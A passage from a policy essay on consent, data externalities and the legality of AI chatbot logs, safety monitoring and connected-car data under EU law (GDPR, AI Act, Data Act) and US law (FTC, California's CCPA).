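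This is a good defence of the translator's discount. She knows what she is selling, she has an alternative, and the company can delete the prompts if she changes her mind. The defence is much weaker for a popular chatbot with a vague policy and a switch that is on by default, because Stigler's argument relies on competition, and a company doesn't have to compete over terms its customers never see. It also assumes that any harm from the deal falls on the people who make it.

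### What one person's data reveals about another

Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar challenged that last assumption in *Too Much Data* (2022). People resemble their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so a company that buys one person's data also learns about others. Economists call this effect on outsiders an *externality*.

In a small version of their model, a company wants to estimate a trait of two colleagues, Ann and Ben, such as how likely they are to fall ill. Each trait is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. If Ann sells data that reveals her trait exactly, the company's uncertainty about Ben's trait, measured as variance, falls from 1 to 1 − ρ². When ρ is 0.8, it falls to 0.36, a reduction of 64%, even though Ben hasn't agreed to anything.

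Suppose that full knowledge of either person is worth $10 to the company, that Ann values her privacy at $5, and that Ben values his at $40. The company pays Ann $5. It gains $10 from what it learns about her and $6.40 from learning 64% of what there is to know about Ben, so it comes out $11.40 ahead. Ann breaks even. Ben, who took no part in the deal, loses 64% of $40, or $25.60. Ann and the company are content with the deal, but the company, Ann and Ben are together $14.20 worse off.

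The deal also lowers the price of Ben's own data, since he has only 36% of his privacy left to sell. If he had valued his full privacy at $8 rather than $40, he would now sell the rest for as little as $2.88. Someone who saw only that price might think he hardly cared about privacy. As more people sell their data, the company has less to learn from each remaining person, so prices keep falling. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that in some circumstances people would be better off if nobody could sell their data at all.

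The MIT students who gave away their friends' addresses for a pizza directly reduced their friends' privacy for their own benefit. Insurers could do something similar with driving data by using volunteers' records to predict the risks of drivers who refused. Refusing would then protect a driver less than she thinks, even if the insurer never receives a record from her car.

Externalities also weaken a result that favours companies. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, if each website must ask for consent separately, consumers do best when the consent banner shows every option clearly and treats closing it as acceptance. But they deliberately leave out how one person's choice affects others.

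These effects aren't always harmful, however. If Ann's log shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a common medicine, the company can correct the fault before Ben asks the same question. Its safety team can protect Ben because of the same correlation that lets an insurer raise his premium. Whether the effects are harmful depends on how the company uses the information, so the model is a much better argument against selling logs to insurers than against using them to find faults.

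### Whether safety monitoring should depend on consent at all

If safety monitoring mainly protects other people, it's odd to let each user decide whether it happens. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fraud emails puts strangers at risk who had no part in the agreement, and he is also especially likely to refuse monitoring. Banks check transfers for money laundering without asking each customer's permission, because launderers would refuse.

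Some evidence supports the claim about other people. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find about 575,000 posts about AI harms among 5.7 million on Reddit. They point out that many people affected by an AI system never use it, and that telemetry can't reveal some of their complaints, such as the fear that a company is using their data without permission. The argument is therefore right that people other than users need protection, but companies can't fully protect them by monitoring users.

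Rowe and colleagues also had to decide how to proceed without consent, since they couldn't ask the people who wrote the Reddit posts they used. They didn't assume that publishing a post amounts to agreeing to research, so they accepted limits on themselves and released only summaries. Private chats would call for stricter limits than these public posts, such as a short retention period, few human readers and an outside check on both.

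If a company needs logs to catch misuse, it shouldn't sell exemptions from them. Under the translator's discount, a fraudster could avoid the logs by paying an extra $5 a month. The discount makes sense only if the company wants the logs for a purpose that doesn't require every user to agree, such as training or product research. Zero data retention for approved businesses is easier to defend, because the provider decides who gets it and can still check each request as it arrives.

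Safety monitoring involves more than finding fraudsters, and the money-laundering comparison doesn't support making all of it compulsory. A company that looks for bad medical answers, for example, is mostly protecting the users who asked the questions, and they have no particular reason to hide. The company could ask for volunteers and still find many of the faults, as the Go team did.

Another danger is that companies will define safety work too broadly. They have a strong incentive to do so if safety work no longer requires consent, and almost any improvement to a model makes it safer in some respect. The FTC's exemption for research at GM already covers making products better as well as safer. Consent is a poor way to stop a fraudster, but it gives ordinary users some power to say no. Without it, they would need another protection, such as a regulator who can inspect what the company does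 with the logs.

A company could reasonably make a narrow kind of monitoring compulsory, with strict limits on who can see the records and for how long, and ask for consent to everything else. It should tell people plainly that the narrow monitoring is compulsory, because an "I agree" button for something that will happen anyway gives them the false impression that they had a choice.

### Treating consent as doubtful

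Even with that division, companies would rely on clicks for training, product research and advertising, and most of those clicks would not meet the five conditions. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, proposed a way to deal with this in his 2024 article *Murky Consent*. He argues that privacy consent is fictitious most of the time, both in the United States, where companies often infer it from silence, and in Europe, where they have to ask for it. He also thinks asking more often would make things worse, because nobody can make thousands of careful decisions.

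Solove would keep consent but have the law treat it as doubtful by default, somewhere between a real yes and no consent at all. A doubtful yes would give a company only a weak and limited permission, which a regulator or court could later find invalid. The company would also have four duties that users couldn't waive by clicking: to ask for consent appropriately, respect users' reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

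Under these rules, the translator could still take her discount, and the company could keep her prompts for 30 days for the purpose it had stated. It couldn't sell them to an agency that rates translators, even if the terms allowed it, because she wouldn't expect the sale and could lose work because of it. The FTC applied a similar idea when it banned GM from disclosing drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, even if a driver consents.

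The proposal fits the experiments well because it doesn't need people to read 5,000 words of terms or turn down a pizza. But it gives regulators a lot of discretion to decide what users expect and which risks are unreasonable, so companies would find it harder to know in advance what a click allows them to do. A user who has read the terms and wants to sell more than a regulator thinks wise would also lose some of the freedom that defenders of the trade want her to have.

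## What European law permits

Part of what Solove proposes is already law in the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a regulator or court can find a user's consent invalid long after she gave it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) that even a company with valid consent may collect only the data it needs for its stated purposes.

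Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and it's often a poor one for safety monitoring. An employer that buys an AI tool to screen CVs has to work out, before using it, whether the tool's logs contain personal data, which company is responsible for each use of them, and which legal basis covers that use.

### Whether a log is personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. That includes a CV. It also includes a question about the boiling point of ethanol if the provider stores it with an account number, because the provider can look up whose account it is.

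Companies often *pseudonymise* data by replacing names with codes. The data is still personal for a company that can reverse the codes, but it may not be for someone who can't. The Court of Justice of the European Union drew this distinction in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency had sent the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. Deloitte didn't have the key to the codes, so the comments weren't necessarily personal data for Deloitte. They were still personal data for the agency, which therefore had to tell the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

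In a 2023 case against the truck maker Scania, the Court similarly held that a vehicle identification number (VIN) is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. A carmaker can usually do this for its own customers. Footage without a VIN is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably recognise a pedestrian, a number plate or the house where the trip began.

Chat logs are especially hard to anonymise because the text itself can identify someone. If a message begins "my mother, who is the mayor of", the place name that follows identifies her even if the provider has deleted the account number.

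### Who answers for each use

The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, who decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. The employer is the controller for the CVs, since it decides to screen applicants and chooses the tool. A provider that only returns an assessment of each CV is the employer's processor.

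The provider becomes a controller when it keeps the CVs to look for misuse of its model, because Article 28(10) treats a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing as a controller for that processing. Under the EDPB's guidelines on these roles, a processor may choose technical details, such as which software to use, but not the "essential means", which include what data to process, how long to keep it and who may see it.

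When Anthropic introduced its retention rule in June 2026, it chose the purpose, the 30 days and the circumstances in which its staff could read a prompt. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had not asked for any of it. Anthropic therefore looks like a controller for the safety logs, at least where it held them itself. A provider can reply that it secures the service for its customers, and that a processor has its own duty to keep data secure. This argument works for detecting a stolen password, but it is much weaker for monitoring that aims to stop the customer from misusing the model. A contract that calls the provider a processor doesn't settle the question, because the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions.

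The employer may share the responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court ruled that the shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. An employer is in a similar position if it chooses a model knowing that the provider will keep the prompts for its own purposes.

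The roles are harder to separate under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer holds the logs and investigates the alerts, but Anthropic still decides which patterns its systems detect. Joint responsibility seems the best description, though no court has ruled on an arrangement like this.

If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis and must answer an applicant who asks what data it holds about him. The employer also needs a legal basis for passing on his CV, and must tell him who receives it. The arrangement is simpler for consumers, because the company that runs the chatbot is the controller from the start. The woman who asks about her mother's medicines has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities, but the company is not exempt.

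### The narrow bases

The most important ruling on how companies can justify collecting data concerns Facebook. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Facebook collecting data about people's visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, went to court, and the EU's highest court ruled in July 2023. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reproduces the court's conclusions.

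Apart from consent, a company can rely on a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or *legitimate interests*. The CJEU interpreted these alternatives strictly.

To rely on a contract, a company must show that the processing is "objectively indispensable" to something the contract promises, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. This is close to the test for technical dependence, so the contract covers storing a chat the user wants to reopen, but not training on it. If a contract covers separate services, the company must justify the data processing for each one. A carmaker, for example, can't use crash response to justify collecting data for a driving score.

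This basis also applies only to a contract with the person whose data the company processes. The employer has a contract with the AI provider, but the recruiter and the applicant do not, so the provider cannot use this basis to process their data.

The possibility that safety logs might save a life is also a weak justification for collecting them. The Court held that a commercial company can't rely on vital interests in an abstract, preventive way to justify collecting data. It also held that a private company can't normally collect data just to help the police prevent or prosecute crimes, because that is unrelated to its business. A chatbot company can look for attacks on its own service, but it would need a different justification to archive everyone's messages in case the police later want them.

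### Consent that comes with a service

Under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must express it by a statement or a clear action, so silence doesn't count. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that a box a lottery website had ticked in advance wasn't valid consent either.

In Europe, a chatbot company can't treat a training switch as consent if the switch was on by default and the user left it on. A company that trains by default therefore needs another legal basis, in practice legitimate interests, and users can object by turning the switch off. Users who think they consented may not have done so under the law.

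The main legal question about bundling is whether consent is freely given. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, a court must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. Under Recital 43, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the GDPR, people can't validly consent where there is a clear imbalance of power. Their consent is also presumed not to be free if they can't accept different kinds of processing separately where appropriate. GM's second screen, which had one pair of buttons for both tyre alerts and Smart Driver, would have been very unlikely to obtain valid consent under this last rule.

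The GDPR's requirement to take "utmost account" of bundling when assessing consent does not ban the practice. The CJEU held that Meta's dominant position didn't by itself prevent users from consenting, but that it made free consent harder for Meta to prove, and Meta bears the burden of proof.

The Court also said that users had to be able to refuse each unnecessary kind of processing without giving up Facebook. Meta therefore had to offer an equivalent service without that processing to anyone who refused, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and it built its next business model around the option to charge that fee.

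### Meta's price for refusing

In November 2023 Meta required European users of Facebook and Instagram to accept personalised advertising, pay to avoid advertising, or stop using the services. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 in the apps.

Regulators call this model "consent or pay". In its April 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that large platforms will in most cases fail to get valid consent if they offer only these two choices. It urged them to consider a free third version with advertising that uses little or no personal data. The fee must not be so high that people effectively have no choice, and they should be able to consent to one purpose without consenting to the others. The EDPB also asked platforms to consider how much people depend on the service, and whether leaving would cut them off from friends or professional contacts.

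The EDPB objected more broadly that personal data isn't a tradeable commodity and that privacy shouldn't become a feature people have to buy. This is in tension with the ruling, because the judges had expressly allowed a fee. The EDPB addressed this by requiring companies to justify both charging a fee and its amount.

Meta also had to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets special rules for companies the EU designates as "gatekeepers". Under Article 5(2), gatekeepers need users' consent to combine personal data across certain services. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2024), lawmakers considered banning the practice but thought a ban would be disproportionate. They instead required consent and an equivalent alternative for users who refuse.

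In April 2025 the European Commission decided that Meta had broken this rule and fined it €200 million. TechRadar's *Meta promises to reduce data sharing for EU users by 2026* explains that the fine covered the period from March 2024, when the obligations took effect, to November 2024, when Meta changed its model. Barczentewicz's *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, based on the press release before the full decision was public, says the Commission found that Meta hadn't offered a less personalised but equivalent service, and that a choice between tracking and payment didn't produce freely given consent.

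By then Meta had added a free option with less personalised advertising. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) complained that this option came late in the sequence of screens and that Meta described it in unclear and slanted language. The Commission left its decision on that version open. In December 2025 Meta agreed to let people choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission called this the first such choice on Meta's networks and promised to collect evidence once it was in place (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). In a March analysis of the new design, BEUC dismissed Meta's changes as minor.

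None of this directly governs a discount for chatbot logs, because the EDPB limited its opinion to large platforms and behavioural advertising, and the Commission's decision concerned a gatekeeper. But the same consent rules apply to everyone, so the reasoning is still useful. The translator who can save $5 a month by letting a small company keep her prompts would probably give valid consent if the company explained the purpose clearly, since she can easily decline or go elsewhere. Her consent would be more doubtful if her whole profession relied on the service, and still more so if the unlogged version cost $50 more.

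ChatGPT and Claude users can refuse training without paying, whereas Facebook users in 2023 had to pay to refuse personalised advertising. Google doesn't charge for refusal either, but if it relied on consent for training, it would have to explain why users who refuse also lose their saved history.

### Legitimate interests and a 30-day log

A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask for consent, but it must pass three tests. It must have a lawful interest and tell people what it is. The processing must be necessary, so the company can't process the data if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. The person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. The CJEU gave particular weight to whether people could reasonably expect the processing, how extensive it was and whether it affected children.

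A consumer chatbot provider might keep every conversation for 30 days to find misuse. The Court accepted network security as a legitimate interest, and the provider might need to examine several requests together to detect, for example, an attacker who sends 300 versions of a prompt.

It is less certain that the provider needs the full text of every conversation for all 30 days. It should be able to show, for example, that it regularly finds attacks in the fourth week that it would have missed if it had deleted the logs after ten days. It should also explain why it couldn't keep only flagged prompts, or numerical summaries of the rest. EFS shows that Anthropic can detect patterns without holding a large customer's logs, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic must hold the logs of a similar customer that is able and willing to use EFS. This has less bearing on consumers, since those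 who commit fraud can't be trusted to investigate their own activity.

The balance will usually favour the provider if it keeps the logs briefly, lets few people read them and doesn't use them for anything else. Most people can expect a chatbot company to look for abuse, particularly if it tells them plainly that it does. They would have more reason to object if their employer or an advertiser could read the same records.

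If the company trains its next model on these conversations, its interest is in improving its product. That can also be a legitimate interest, and the Court didn't rule this out for Meta. But the Court found it "doubtful" that product improvement could justify Meta's data collection, which was vast and which users couldn't reasonably expect. A company that trains only on its chatbot's conversations collects data from fewer places than Facebook did, but people may tell a chatbot things they would never post on Facebook.

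A company may also struggle to show that training on users' chats without consent is necessary, because it can often ask them first. In 2024 the Court considered a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. It accepted that a commercial interest could be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. An AI company can make a better case, because users who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and a model trained only on volunteers' chats might serve everyone else badly. The company would still have to show that this is a real problem and that other data couldn't fix it.

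| | Safety log kept for 30 days | Training on the same log |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Security of the service | A better product |
| Necessity | Strong for patterns across requests, weaker for full text after the first weeks | Weaker, since the company could often ask for volunteers |
| What users expect | Some checking for abuse | Depends heavily on what the company tells them |
| Effect on users | Ends largely with deletion, unless staff act on the log | Continues in the model after deletion |
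| Likely result | Lawful with tight limits | Uncertain, and poor without an easy way to refuse |

The same log can be lawful to use for one purpose but not for another. A company that may keep a conversation for safety can't later use it for training unless it shows that training is compatible with the original purpose or finds a new legal basis.

European authorities haven't ruled out training AI on personal data. In another 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests could be a legal basis for AI development, and gave better threat detection as an example. It also suggested giving people an unconditional right to opt out. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, partly because users could object. Training on private conversations is harder to justify because users haven't made them public.

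Users can also object under Article 21 to processing based on legitimate interests, but the company can continue if it has compelling grounds. This test distinguishes fairly well between checking for fraud and training models. A provider has a good reason to keep checking a suspected fraudster who objects, but it hardly ever has a compelling reason to train on one particular user's chats.

### Sensitive subjects in ordinary conversations

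Logs that contain sensitive data need more than a legal basis. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not an exception. The CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

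Taken literally, this is a serious problem for any company that stores chats. The question about two medicines is health data, and so is much of what people ask chatbots. The company could ask the woman for explicit consent, but the data is about her mother. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public, but only if they published it themselves, and a private chat isn't public.

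Providers can argue from a 2019 case about search engines, in which the Court accepted that Google couldn't check every page in advance for sensitive data and applied the prohibition mainly when someone asked it to remove a result. The Cologne court used similar reasoning about Meta's training data. But a chatbot company invites people to type and chooses to keep what they write, while a search engine lists pages that other people have published. Until the Court considers a chatbot case, companies that keep full conversations are taking a legal risk, which they can reduce by filtering early and keeping data only briefly.

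Article 4a of the AI Act, which lawmakers added in July 2026, creates an exception that lets companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias if strictly necessary. An employer could use applicants' ethnic origin, for example, to check whether its CV tool treats them differently. It must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. Because of the ban on sharing, an employer that finds a problem this way can send the provider its conclusions but not the applicants' data.

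### Data taken from a phone or a car

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, separately requires consent when a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it. The exceptions are when this is needed only to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. A company can't rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. The rule also applies to data that isn't personal, as the Court confirmed in *Planet49*.

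The ePrivacy rule covers access to a user's device, regardless of how revealing the data is. Cox's original plan for Go telemetry collected only totals without any identifier, but it would probably have needed consent in Europe because the program read them from users' computers to help its developers, not to provide something users had requested. A message sent to a chatbot can reveal more, but it fits the exception for requested services, so the company's later use of it depends mainly on the GDPR.

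The EDPB regards a connected car as a device of this kind. A navigation service can read the car's position because the driver has asked for directions, but a manufacturer that wants road footage for training needs consent. Under the EDPB's guidelines on connected cars, a company that later wants to reuse the data for a new purpose must ask again or point to a law that allows it, even if the new purpose seems compatible with the old one. GM asked its customers once at the dealership, so passing their driving data to a data company years later would have failed this test.

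European law also shows that a car can call for help without tracking its driver. New models approved since spring 2018 must have eCall, which contacts the emergency services after a serious crash and sends the car's location. The system must not make the car traceable in normal use. Manufacturers therefore have no technical reason to log a car's position every three seconds for crash response.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives owners and renters of connected products more control over the data those products generate. They can obtain the data, usually free of charge, and have the manufacturer send it to someone else, such as an independent garage. Before a sale or lease, the seller or lessor must tell the customer what data the product can generate and how to get it. A manufacturer needs a contract with the user to use non-personal data, such as engine temperature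 readings that it can't link to anyone. The law also covers voice assistants to the extent that they interact with a connected product.

The Data Act doesn't stop a buyer from signing that contract without reading it. It also doesn't replace the GDPR. If a company leases a car and asks for its journey data, the manufacturer needs a valid legal basis to hand over personal data about the employee who drives it. Without that requirement, a law meant to give users control of their products would let an employer collect data on its drivers' movements.

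### Employees and applicants

Employers rarely get valid consent from their staff. In its guidelines on consent, the EDPB considers it unlikely that an employee can refuse without fearing the consequences, and it has the same concern about future employees. An applicant who ticks a box to allow AI screening may reasonably think that refusing would lead to rejection.

The EDPB allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. An employer could similarly let staff volunteer their AI chats for a study while everyone else uses the same tool without being studied. Adding a monitoring clause to the employment contract would not obtain valid consent.

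For compulsory monitoring, most private employers therefore rely on legitimate interests or on national employment law, where the GDPR lets countries adopt more specific rules. German works councils, for instance, have a right to negotiate over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. But the Court ruled in December 2024, in a case about a company that moved its employees' data to the Workday software, that an agreement with a works council can't lower the GDPR's standards. Collective bargaining gives employees a say that a consent button doesn't, but the monitoring must still pass the three tests.

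The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has also set limits on monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company recorded an engineer's messages on an account meant for customers, including messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. He knew the company forbade private use. The court still found a violation of his right to privacy, because the Romanian courts had failed to check whether he knew how far the monitoring would go and whether the company could have used less intrusive methods.

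Tools that let employers retrieve AI transcripts raise the same questions. An employer investigating a leak can probably search the relevant chats if it has told staff it might do so. It would struggle to justify reading every programmer's questions for six years in case they help with promotion decisions.

### Monitoring that the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some monitoring, mainly for *high-risk* systems, which include tools for hiring, credit and education. The CV tool is high-risk. Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*).

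| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to its risks |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Watch the system in use, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life |
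| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

Article 73 shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply to hiring tools and most other stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards.

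Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act, and they still apply from August 2026. This probably makes little difference in practice, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

Many existing tools will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a CV tool on the market before December 2027, these rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Cooley notes that later copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An applicant could therefore encounter a monitored tool at one company and an older, unmonitored one at another.

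Once a duty applies, the company can rely on its legal obligation and doesn't need consent. But Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not of everything anyone typed. For the CV tool, a useful record might contain the model version, the score, the time and whether the recruiter overrode the score. Article 2(7), reproduced as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves data protection law in force, so a provider can't use the Act to justify keeping more than it needs.

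A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so these articles don't require its provider to keep users' conversations. Article 55 sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must track and report serious incidents and assess the risks their models create. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. It calls for monitoring after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums and logging that protects privacy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026.

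The code therefore supports Anthropic's claim that it needs to look for misuse after release, but doesn't require a 30-day log of everyone's prompts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's EFS look much closer to the logging the code refers to.

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate safeguards. The EU lists filters, training the model to refuse, and abuse detection as possible safeguards. It says companies that control access to their systems could also follow up and report misuse, if they fully comply with privacy law. Providers of image generators therefore have a good legal argument for checking prompts, but not for keeping every harmless one.

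The AI Office also gained the power to order some companies to preserve data it needs for an investigation. The power covers most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Such an order could override a company's usual deletion schedule, so users can't treat a promise to delete data within 30 days as absolute.

### Changes still under negotiation

The rules on training may soon loosen. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second set of changes, covering the GDPR, the cookie rules and the Data Act (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The draft would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI, and would create an exception for some of the sensitive data that ends up in training sets.

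The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). They also want to open up personal data for AI training and reduce the number of cookie banners (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Privacy groups call the training rule a blanket permission.

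Employees may lose more than consumers under the Commission's proposal. Turki (2026), in an item on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute finds that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by requesting their own data. A programmer whose employer keeps her AI transcripts might need the same right to find out what the company has stored.

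The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the political groups were far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The changes were still a proposal in mid-November. For now, a company that trains on European users' chats has to pass the existing three tests, and a carmaker has to ask before it takes training footage from someone's car.

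## What United States law permits

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so a company usually doesn't need a legal basis to record how people use its product. Congress has instead passed laws for particular kinds of data. The health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it usually doesn't protect people who ask a consumer chatbot about medicines. The children's privacy law, COPPA, requires online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting data from a child under 13. For cars, Foley & Lardner's *Connected Vehicle AI* describes a patchwork of state privacy laws, federal enforcement and vehicle safety rules. Otherwise, a company can monitor its users as long as it doesn't deceive them, treat them unfairly or break state law.

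### Deception and unfairness

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can make a practice deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

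Suppose the translator's AI service promises to use her prompts only to improve its software, and then sells them to an agency that rates translators. This is deceptive, because she would probably have refused if she had known. If the company had promised nothing, the sale could still be unfair, because it might cost her work and she couldn't avoid a sale she knew nothing about. If the company had told her plainly about the sale before she signed up, both arguments would be much weaker. Federal law therefore does more to make companies describe a bundle honestly than to limit what they can put in it, and it has no general equivalent of Europe's rule that consent must be freely given.

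The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this law, but it can get an order, as it did against General Motors, and seek fines if the company breaks that order.

The FTC applied these ideas to AI in a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, which warned developers about changing their terms to get more data from their users. A company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts training on people's data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The FTC had taken a similar position two decades earlier, when it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with changing its privacy policy without notice or consent so that it could share customers' data (Security Boulevard, *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024).

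By this standard, Anthropic's change of August 2025 looks fairly safe, because the company showed existing users a pop-up and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats. A company takes a much greater risk if it edits a help page and applies the weaker promise to data it already holds.

### When California requires consent

About 20 states have general privacy laws, and California's does the most to regulate the exchange of data for benefits. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. According to Lathrop GPM, the state's privacy regulator approved new regulations in September 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026.

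The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) don't require consent for most data collection. A company must say what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. It can then use the data for purposes that people would reasonably expect, or for disclosed purposes compatible with those, as far as the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate. It must get consent for any other use.

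In the regulations' two examples of how to judge compatibility, using data to repair errors in the service a customer asked for is close to what she expects, but a cloud storage company's use of it to develop unrelated facial recognition is not. A chatbot provider could therefore probably use logs to correct dangerous medical answers without asking users. Training is harder to classify. A provider can argue that training the next version of the same chatbot improves the service, but that argument would be weaker for a separate product.

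When a company does need consent, California's standard is close to Europe's. Staying silent, closing a pop-up or accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Consent obtained through a *dark pattern*, a design that substantially impairs people's ability to choose, doesn't count either, even if the company didn't intend to manipulate anyone.

The regulations also directly restrict bundling. An app that finds cheap petrol nearby needs the driver's location and can use it for that without asking for consent. But it can't require her to let it sell her location to data brokers as a condition of using the service. It has to offer the sale as a separate choice.

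### Payment for data in California

The translator can save $5 a month by letting the company keep her prompts. Under California law, this discount is a *financial incentive*, which means a lower price, better service or other benefit that a business offers for collecting, retaining, selling or sharing personal information.

Before a user joins, the company must give her a notice that summarises the offer, lists the kinds of data involved and explains how to join and withdraw. The notice must also include a good-faith estimate of what her data is worth to the company and the method used to calculate it. She then has to opt in, and the company can't select that option for her or make it more prominent than the option to refuse.

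The *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (Justia, 2023) lets a user withdraw consent at any time. If the user refuses consent, the company generally must wait at least 12 months before asking again. The company also can't use incentives that are "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious".

The price difference must be reasonably related to the value of the user's data to the company. If the company can't make a good-faith estimate of that value, or can't show the relationship, it can't offer the difference. In the regulations' example, a music service has a free version and a $5 version, and only paying customers can stop the company from selling their data. This is unlawful discrimination unless the $5 is reasonably related to the value of the data to the company.

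The company must document its method of valuing the data. It has to consider at least one of the following:

- the marginal value of collecting, selling or deleting one consumer's data
- the average value of doing so
- the total value of consumers' data, divided by the number of consumers
- revenue from selling, collecting or retaining the data
- expenses related to selling, collecting or retaining it
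- expenses related to the incentive or price difference itself
- profit from selling, collecting or retaining the data
- any other practical and reasonably reliable method that the company uses in good faith.

Suppose 10,000 customers accept the $15 plan instead of the $20 one. Their prompts save the company $720,000 a year that it used to spend on sample texts, and storing and cleaning the prompts costs $120,000. The company's net gain is $600,000 a year, or $60 per customer. That is $5 a month, so the discount matches the value of the data.

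If the company charged $25 for the unlogged plan and $15 for the logged one, the $10 difference would be twice the value of the data. The company would then be charging more for privacy than it loses by not having users' prompts, which the rule is meant to prevent.

But the result depends heavily on the method. One more customer's prompts would add little to those of 10,000 others, so their marginal value might be only 50 cents a month, which would make even the original $5 discount ten times too large. The regulations allow both methods and set no maximum ratio, so a company is largely free to choose the one that supports its price.

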